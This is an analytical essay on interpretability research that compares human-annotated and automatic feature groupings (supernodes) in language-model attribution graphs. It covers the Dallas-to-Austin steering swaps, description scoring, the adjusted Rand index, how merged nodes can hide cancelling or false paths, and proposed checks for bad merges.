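The same Dallas graph is used in the only test comparing how human and automatic groups affect the model. Birardi and Paulo took the question for each of the other 49 states, suppressed that state's features, amplified the features of the Dallas graph, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". As in their other swaps, they searched over field subsets and strengths for the labelled groups, and they counted a state as a success if any of these runs produced "Austin".

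| Amplified features | States redirected to Austin | Features amplified per run | Median tuned strength | Influence of the amplified features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 | 4.1 | 0.067 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.014 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 100 | 2.4 | 0.146 |
| Human features with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 | – | 0.004 |

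The two-state difference is too small to show which groups are better. Even if the automatic groups had reached every state that the human groups reached, plus two more, equally good methods would produce a two-to-nothing split in one direction or the other half the time. The real overlap is probably smaller, since Birardi and Paulo name Missouri and North Dakota as states that only the human groups reach, which makes the difference even weaker evidence.

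Their state-by-state breakdown needs some caution, though. It lists 22 states as reached by every method except the one with shuffled labels, but the sets of most influential features reach at most six states. The breakdown probably includes results from an earlier version of the influential-feature control, which used the program's labels to choose subsets.

The human groups did about as well as the automatic groups with an average of four amplified features instead of 96, and at half the strength. For this reason, Birardi and Paulo call the human groups the most natural of the conditions they tested. The annotator's groups are clearly better here if the goal is the smallest set of features that carries the answer. The automatic groups include many features that this intervention doesn't need, although some of them may matter for other questions about the graph.

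The suppressed features came from automatic groups in every condition, about 1,250 features per state, because no human groups exist for the other 49 graphs. The figure of 38 therefore comes from suppressing automatic groups for one state and amplifying human groups for Texas. This probably has little effect on the comparison, since suppressing even random features usually removes the original answer, and the choice of amplified features determines what replaces it. However, nobody has tested whether a human annotator's groups would work for suppression.

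Dallas is also the only target. How well a swap works depends heavily on the target state, and some states, such as Nevada and Maine, hardly work as targets. Either an annotator's four features or the automatic groups might do much worse on one of those.

### Describing the same groups

Arora and colleagues use eight hand-built groups of neurons for the Texas circuit. They kept these groups and compared an expert's descriptions with a language model's. Both had the same evidence. They didn't check whether their clustering method finds the hand-built groups.

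They scored both sets with the method ADAG uses for its own labels. A simulator model predicts a group's attributions from its description, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and the real attributions. A score of 1 means perfect correlation and 0 means none.

| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, model | Outputs, human | Outputs, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
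| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The expert and the model tied on average for inputs, but the expert did better on all three say-X groups, and the model did better on every concept group except Texas. Say-X features tend to fire on small words before an answer, so it is harder to describe what drives them by pointing to particular words. With only eight groups, this pattern could be a coincidence.

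For outputs, the model did at least as well as the expert on every group. Part of this lead may come from the set-up. The model wrote 20 descriptions per group, and Arora and colleagues kept the one that did best on the same score they then report, while the expert apparently had one attempt per group. In a separate experiment on input descriptions, going from 5 attempts to 20 improved the scores substantially. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also both writer and simulator for the outputs, and it may interpret its own phrasing better than a person's.

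The result is encouraging for naming existing groups, but it provides no evidence on whether ADAG's clusters resemble an analyst's groups. ADAG puts Dallas and Texas in a single cluster, while the hand-built version keeps them apart.

### Measuring the overlap between two groupings

The most direct comparison is to measure how closely a method's groups match an analyst's. None of the three papers seems to report such a measure, even in the appendices. Birardi and Paulo use a suitable measure, the adjusted Rand index, but only to compare their four feature roles with clusters from standard algorithms.

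The index is computed from pairs of features. Suppose an analyst sorts six features into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, while a program produces {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. The two groupings differ only in where they place *c*. Of the 15 pairs, the analyst puts 6 in the same group and the program puts 7 in the same group. Four pairs are together in both groupings: ab, de, df and ef.

Two groupings with these sizes would share some pairs by luck, on average 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The index measures how far the real overlap exceeds this number, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

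$$\text{ARI} = \frac{n_{\text{both}} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(n_{\text{hand}} + n_{\text{auto}}) - E} = \frac{4 - 2.8}{6.5 - 2.8} \approx 0.32$$

where $n_{\text{hand}}$, $n_{\text{auto}}$ and $n_{\text{both}}$ count the pairs that are together in the analyst's version, in the program's version and in both, and $E$ is the number expected by chance. Without the correction for chance, the two versions agree on 10 of the 15 pairs (4 together in both and 6 apart in both), which sounds much better than 0.32.

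Ungrouped features complicate the calculation because the index can only compare groupings of the same items. One option is to treat "ungrouped" as another group. If the graph also had 20 features that both the analyst and the program left ungrouped, the index would rise from 0.32 to 0.97, although their groupings would still differ on *c*. In the reference graphs, where most features are ungrouped, an index calculated this way would mainly measure agreement about which features to leave ungrouped.

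It would be clearer to report two numbers, the share of the analyst's features that the program also groups and the adjusted Rand index for the features that both group.

The index also treats all disagreements alike, although some matter more than others. If the program splits {d, e, f} into {d, e} and {f}, a reader can easily merge them again. If it puts *c* in with the wrong features, the reader gets a wrong account of what *c* does. To tell these cases apart, researchers could report what share of the pairs the program groups together are also together in the analyst's version, and the reverse. In the example with *c*, the shares are 4 of 7 and 4 of 6. If the program had only split off *f*, they would be 4 of 4 and 4 of 6. The automatic groups in the side-by-side graphs look like this second case, since they are finer and mostly stay within the human ones, but confirming this would require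 counting the pairs.

### What a fair comparison would need

More than one analyst would have to annotate each graph. If two experienced analysts reached an index of only 0.5 with each other, a program that reached 0.5 with either of them would agree with that analyst as closely as the other analyst did. At the usual estimate of one to two hours per graph, a second annotation of all 15 reference graphs would take 15 to 30 hours. The program would also have to be run repeatedly, since GPT-5 mini may group borderline features differently each time.

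Analysts and programs should also start from the same list, perhaps the 50 most influential features, and decide whether to group each one. "Ungrouped" would then always mean that someone had considered the feature and rejected it. Detection tests could draw their distractors from features that all the analysts had rejected, which would remove the penalty for annotators who group only a few features.

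No one has run the three automatic methods on the same graph, but it is possible in principle. GPT-5 mini can describe transcoder features or neurons, ADAG's clustering accepts either, and Birardi and Paulo expect probe prompts to work on neurons. A comparison should use graphs for arithmetic prompts and sentences that depend on grammar, as well as for factual questions.

Hand-annotating more graphs of state capitals would be the easiest way to improve the causal part of the comparison. Nine more would take 9 to 18 hours and, together with the Dallas graph, would allow 90 swaps with human groups on both sides. Each swap could then be repeated with automatic groups cut down to the same number of features, using fields and a strength chosen in advance on other states.

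## What a merged node can hide

An automatic group can misrepresent the model even if it exactly matches an analyst's, because analysts also merge features that do different things. How badly it does so depends on the edges of the features inside the group.

### Features that cancel out

Suppose features A and B each receive +4 from the same source. A adds 3 to the score of an output token and B subtracts 3. The merged node receives 8 and contributes 3 − 3 = 0, so it appears to do nothing. Ablating the whole group leaves the output unchanged, which seems to confirm this, but ablating A alone would lower the score by 3, and ablating B alone would raise it by 3.

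The balance may also hold only on this prompt. A transcoder feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Suppose A's threshold is 1, B's is 3, and both receive an input of 2 on another prompt. A then fires at half its earlier strength and B doesn't fire, so the score rises by 1.5, although a reader of the merged graph would expect no effect.

Influence scores hide the conflict in a different way, because they ignore signs. Suppose A adds 3 to a token's score, B subtracts 3, and a third feature, C, adds 2. By absolute size, A and B account for 6 of the 8 units, so the merged node gets 75% of the influence and C gets 25%. But A and B cancel, so C alone would have produced the same token score.

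In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for Michael Jordan's sport, "say a sport" features promote basketball, football and other sports, while basketball features promote "basketball" and suppress "football". Someone sorting by topic could easily put them all in one "sports" group. Suppose the say-a-sport features add 2 to the logit of each sport, and the basketball features add 3 to the logit of "basketball" and subtract 2 from that of "football". The merged node then adds 5 to "basketball" and nothing to "football", so the reader can't see that one path raises "football" and another lowers it.

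Merging a concept's features with its say-X features causes a similar problem, which is why Patel and colleagues forbid it in their instructions. If Texas features add 3 to "Austin" and say-Texas features add 3 to "Texas", the merged node raises both answers equally, so suppressing it leaves the gap between them unchanged. Suppressing only the Texas features would favour "Texas", the wrong answer, while suppressing only the say-Texas features would favour "Austin", the right one.

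### Paths that don't exist

Merging can also create false connections. Suppose source S1 activates feature A, which activates target T1, and source S2 activates feature B, which activates target T2. Every edge carries 4, and nothing passes from S1 to T2. Merging A and B produces a node that receives 4 from each source and sends 4 to each target. A reader can't tell which input went where and would naturally assume that the node mixes them evenly. S1 then appears to send 2 to T2 instead of 0, and 2 to T1 instead of 4.

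The size of this error has a simple formula. Let *T* be the total flow through a group, and let $w_m$ be the share of it that passes through member *m*. Let $p_m(s)$ be the share of *m*'s input that comes from source *s*, and $q_m(t)$ the share of its output that goes to target *t*. The true flow from *s* to *t* and the flow that the merged graph implies are

$$F_{\text{true}} = T\sum_m w_m\, p_m(s)\, q_m(t) \qquad\qquad F_{\text{merged}} = T\Big(\sum_m w_m\, p_m(s)\Big)\Big(\sum_m w_m\, q_m(t)\Big)$$

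The true flow uses the average of a product, and the merged flow uses the product of two averages. The difference between those is a covariance, so

$$F_{\text{true}} - F_{\text{merged}} = T\;\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(p(s),\, q(t)\big)$$

For S1 and T2, *p* is 1 for A and 0 for B, while *q* is 0 for A and 1 for B. The average of the products is 0 and the product of the averages is 1/4, so the covariance is −1/4. With a total flow of 8, the merged graph therefore overstates the flow between S1 and T2 by 2.

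A covariance is zero whenever one of the two quantities is constant, so merging preserves every flow if all the members receive their input from the same sources in the same proportions, or if they all send their output to the same targets in the same proportions. A group of two must meet one of these conditions, or at least one flow will be wrong. A larger group can meet neither and still preserve every flow. For example, merging four features gives the right totals if they carry equal flows, one along each of the paths S1 to T1, S1 to T2, S2 to T1 and S2 to T2.

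Merging features that differ only slightly causes little error, because the error depends on the product of the differences in their inputs and outputs. Suppose two features each carry half of a total flow of 100. One draws 60% of its input from S1 and sends 70% of its output to T1. For the other, both shares are 50%. The error in the merged node's flow from S1 to T1 is 100 × 1/4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

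The derivation assumes that each feature passes on exactly as much as it receives, which is true of influence but not of raw edge weights. With raw weights, members with different inputs must have the same effect per unit of activation on each target, not just effects in the same proportions.

Neither condition rules out cancellation. In the example with +3 and −3, both features have the same single source, so the merged total of zero is correct but hides the mechanism. Requiring both profiles to be similar, as the harmonic mean in ADAG does, is stricter than necessary to preserve flows, but it keeps most opposing features apart.

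### Lumpability and causal abstraction

The condition on inputs is close to a known result about Markov chains, which are random processes where the next step depends only on the current state. Influence in an attribution graph follows such a process, a walk that starts at the output and repeatedly steps back to one of the current node's inputs, choosing each with probability equal to its share. The walk ends at a prompt token or an error node. For a graph with one output token, a node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it.

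A Markov chain is lumpable if merging its states into groups gives another Markov chain, whatever the starting point. This requires any two states in a group to have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups. Members of a supernode must therefore receive the same share of their input from each of the other supernodes, though not necessarily from the same features. For example, two Texas features could get input from different Dallas features, as long as both get 70% of their input from the Dallas group. Whether the Texas features can be safely merged depends on how the analyst has grouped the nodes that feed them.

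The condition on outputs is less robust because it can depend on which output token the analyst asks about. A feature's input shares are the same for every token, but it may affect "Austin" and "Texas" through different routes. A group that preserves the flows for one answer can therefore distort them for a competing one.

Lumpability also exposes a weakness in the edge formula that Ameisen and colleagues use for supernodes. The formula weights each target feature by the fraction of its input that comes from outside the group, rather than by its influence. Suppose a Texas group contains a feature with an influence of 0.30, driven entirely by Dallas, and one with an influence of 0.02, driven entirely by the word "state". The formula gives both sources an edge of 0.5, while weighting by influence gives 0.94 for Dallas and 0.06 for "state". If all the members had the same input shares, the weights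 wouldn't matter, so a large gap between the two averages is a sign that the group merges features with different inputs. Automatic groups are more prone to this problem because they tend to include many weak features.

Causal abstraction also requires agreement under intervention. In this theory, a simple model can stand in for a detailed one if changing a variable in the simple model predicts the effect of the corresponding change in the detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop the theory in *Causal Abstraction*.

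The merged node in the false-path example fails this requirement. Suppose an intervention leaves its total activation at 4, half the original. If A is at 4 and B at 0, T1 receives 4 and T2 receives nothing. If both are at 2, each target receives 2. The merged node's value is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict what either target receives.

The usual steering test wouldn't reveal this. Analysts multiply every member of a group by the same factor, so A and B rise and fall together and both targets change exactly as the merged graph predicts. Patel and colleagues ran this kind of test on their groups for intermediate states and countries. Scaling a group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling it raised that probability, whether or not Gemma had originally answered correctly. This is good evidence that the groups affect the answer, but weak evidence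 that their members play the same role. Ablating S1 in the example would be more informative, because the merged graph predicts that both targets fall to 2, but T1 actually falls to 0 and T2 stays at 4.

Birardi and Paulo credit Geiger and colleagues with separating three levels of claim about a model. These levels can be told apart only by intervening on the model. Birardi and Paulo place their own groups at the lower two levels, because the highest would require them to have fully identified the variables the model uses internally.

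### Successive steps under one label

False paths are most likely where a mechanism repeats a concept. In a simplified version of the Copenhagen and Denmark features that Ameisen and colleagues found, the word "Copenhagen" activates an early Copenhagen feature, which activates a Denmark feature. The Denmark feature then activates a late Copenhagen feature, which determines the output. Each step supplies all the input to the next.

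Merging the two Copenhagen features gives a node that receives half its input from the word and half from Denmark. Half the word's influence on the output then seems to bypass Denmark. In the real chain, all of it passes through Denmark, so ablating the Denmark feature would remove the whole effect. The merged graph also has arrows in both directions between Copenhagen and Denmark, so a reader can't tell which came first.

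Ameisen and colleagues' preference for groups whose members promote one another can lead analysts to make such merges, since a feature that promotes another is upstream of it. Merging the two is harmless if the later feature only repeats the earlier one, but it causes an error when something else enters between them, as Denmark does here. The preference for members whose effects have the same sign prevents cancellation but not this error, because every edge in the chain is positive.

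Groups from both GPT-5 mini and probe prompting can span many layers, so they can contain such chains. They can also span token positions, which hides the attention step that carries information between them.

One of the two Wikipedia graphs that Patel and colleagues singled out as interesting shows why the order of features can matter. Gemma continues "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and then with "of the Flathead River". Groups related to rivers are active even though the text never mentions water, and Patel and colleagues suggest that these features reflect planning ahead. This is plausible if river features appear first and then activate the features that promote "Fork". But a river group could also include late features that mainly promote "Fork" in its river sense. A merged node doesn't show which is the case, so checking the claim about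 planning requires the separate features and their edges.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that merged nodes often hide distinct steps. After separating the steps of addition, they write that labels such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request" probably combine features with specialised roles at different depths.

### Groups that mean something else

Some groups have members that all fire on the right words but don't represent what the label suggests. Two failed entity swaps in Birardi and Paulo's experiments probably involved such groups.

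One swap starts with a question about who founded the company that makes Windows and tries to change the company to Oculus, whose founder is Palmer Luckey. The program suppressed 16 features from the Windows "company" groups and amplified 42 from the Oculus ones. This removed the original answer, but "Palmer" never rose above zero. The most likely next token was "Rift", the name of the Oculus headset, at about 55%, and the continuation read like a product description. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the "company" groups encode the product. Since "Oculus" names both the company and its headsets, features that fire on the word could easily represent either.

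The other swap replaces Scout Finch, from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, with Huckleberry Finn, so the model should name Mark Twain. The program amplified 176 features, the most for any swap in the Books domain. It names groups after word fragments, and 64 of these features were in a group called "Finn" and 65 in one called "uckleberry". The model produced "'s first novel", and the probability of "Mark" peaked at about 8%. Birardi and Paulo blame interference between the two groups and note that "Finn" is a common ending.

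The grouping in the Finn swap seems to have two faults. It splits one name between two groups, and each group may mix features for the character with features for the book, because the name is also in the title. The two groups make up 73% of the amplified features, which leaves 47 for everything else, including the author. Birardi and Paulo's account of the experiment is also unclear. They say the failed run used the book and author groups, but they also say that this choice of groups rescues the pair.

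Birardi and Paulo warn that their explanations of individual swaps are hypotheses and that they picked extreme cases. In the Oculus swap, the transcoder may lack good features for the company. Amplifying the features that promote "Rift" separately from the rest of the "company" group would help settle this. If amplifying the rest raised "Palmer", the problem would be the merge.

A third failure is that a group can be too coarse. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model output "Kansas is Hutchinson", naming a Kansas city that isn't the capital. The features in the Kansas group seem to represent Kansas cities in general. The group would be enough to show that the swap moved the model's answer to the right state, but not to explain how the model produces the answer Topeka.

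Features with several unrelated meanings complicate any test on new text. Ameisen and colleagues accept such features when one meaning is relevant, and Birardi and Paulo argue that a feature need only have a clear meaning within the family of prompts under study. That standard is reasonable for one graph, but a feature that fires on both Michael Jordan and "synergy" could make the Michael Jordan group look active in a business article. The group's activity on other text therefore isn't evidence that the model is representing him.

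### Influence through attention

The conditions for safe merging apply only to flows in the graph, and the graph leaves out influence on where attention goes. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The model correctly answers "B", and the graph traces this answer largely to a feature that fires after "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that seem to fire on the correct option in such questions. These features act through attention, and interventions showed that they matter a great deal.

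Two features could therefore have identical edges even though one marks an option's letter and the other draws attention to the correct option. A method that compares edges or attribution profiles would merge them, and the merge would pass the numerical checks above. Birardi and Paulo build their groups from graphs with frozen attention but let attention change during swaps, and they think this mismatch plausibly explains some of the steering failures.

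*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. This could separate features that look alike in ordinary graphs, but it also makes the grouping problem larger. Attention depends on pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. If each position has a hundred active features, there are 10,000 possible pairs between them. None of the three automatic methods uses this information yet.

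### When a coarse group is good enough

Merging is still useful because nobody can read a graph with hundreds of nodes. A group only has to be accurate for the claim it is used to support. Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses, and in that case a mistaken group leads to only one failed experiment.

Many hand-built groups also satisfy the conditions fairly well. The three "Digital" features in Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph have nearly the same source and targets, so merging them should introduce almost no error on that prompt. Features that differ in irrelevant ways can be safe to merge for the same reason. On the Dallas prompt, Patel and colleagues would allow the neighbouring southern states to be grouped together, separately from Texas, because the differences between Oklahoma and Louisiana don't explain why the model says "Austin".

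Which features can be merged depends on the claim. To show that Texas features help to produce "Austin", the group only needs to have that effect as a whole. To show that the model identifies Texas before it retrieves a capital, the group must not combine features from before and after that step. To show that two routes are independent, the analyst has to keep them in separate nodes. Ameisen and colleagues kept the "sport" and "Michael Jordan" groups separate, which let them show that ablating either one greatly reduced "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group.

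The weakness of this defence is that a diagram often stays in use after it has served its original purpose. Someone who builds a group to test whether Texas matters may later publish the graph, and readers will treat each arrow as a step in the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is very coarse, since they usually perturb whole groups and check the direction of the effects, whereas the graph makes predictions about individual features.

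### Checks that would expose a bad merge

| Check | What it can expose | Who has run something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare members' input and output proportions | false paths | apparently nobody, for supernodes |
| Steer parts of a group separately | cancellation, mixed meanings | Birardi and Paulo, for whole fields |
| Ablate one source and watch each target | false paths | Ameisen and colleagues, on a few graphs |
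| Observe the members on other prompts | features that coincide on only one prompt | Birardi and Paulo, Arora and colleagues |

Comparing proportions takes the least work because it needs only the graph. A program could compute the covariance error for every source and target of a group and flag the groups with the most misplaced flow. It could also check for opposing signs by comparing the sum of a group's effects on each output with the sum of their absolute values, which are 0 and 6 in the example with +3 and −3. Arora and colleagues' measure of opposing pairs is a rougher version of this sign check.

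Steering the parts has shown large effects where researchers have tried it. For each entity, Birardi and Paulo steered the input, intermediate and answer fields separately and together, which amounts to splitting one large "everything about Texas" node. These are the success rates at the default strength:

| Amplified and suppressed fields | USA | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | 8.3% | 8.9% |
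| Intermediate only | 24.1% | 63.3% |
| Answer only | 19.8% | 10.0% |
| Intermediate and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% |
| All three | 31.5% | 5.6% |

For Books, adding the character's features to those for the book and author cuts the success rate from 66.7% to 5.6%. Someone who tested only the merged node would wrongly conclude that its features can't redirect the answer. Nobody appears to have systematically split the individual supernodes this way. The closest case is the pair of "green" features from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which look alike but have different effects when inhibited.

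A half-group might fail just because it is weaker, as the small subsets of Birardi and Paulo's Facebook group did, so the comparison should be between the directions of the two halves' effects. If one half raises "Palmer" and the other raises "Rift", they don't belong together, even if neither changes the model's answer. Splitting a group by layer would test for successive steps, and splitting it by the sign of its output effects would test for cancellation. A random split gives a baseline for how much two halves differ when the division is arbitrary.

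Tests on other prompts have mostly checked whether group names are stable. When a feature appears in the graphs of two questions from the same domain, probe prompting puts it in the same group 77% of the time for USA, 71% for Paintings, 65% for Products and 48% for Books. Some changes are appropriate, because the new question has a different answer. But a stable name may only mean that the naming rules are consistent. A stricter test would track a group's members from one prompt to another. A "Texas" group that lost half its members on a question about Houston would have merged the city of Dallas with the state, as ADAG's "Dallas Texas" cluster seems to do.

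Coherent labels can't replace these checks. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), which Birardi and Paulo cite, reports that automatic interpretability scores can be similar for a trained transformer and one with random weights. The random network has learned nothing about Texas or its capital, but its features can presumably still fire consistently on particular words, because different words enter the network as different vectors, and a language model can describe that pattern well.

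The result concerns individual features of sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't directly show that supernodes would score well in a random network. But the feature detection test for supernodes also rewards descriptions that fit together, so it could have the same weakness. Patel and colleagues' random baseline shuffles features within a trained model's graph, which tests whether the grouping is better than chance. Running the whole method on a randomly initialised copy of Gemma would instead test how much of the score depends on the model having learned anything.
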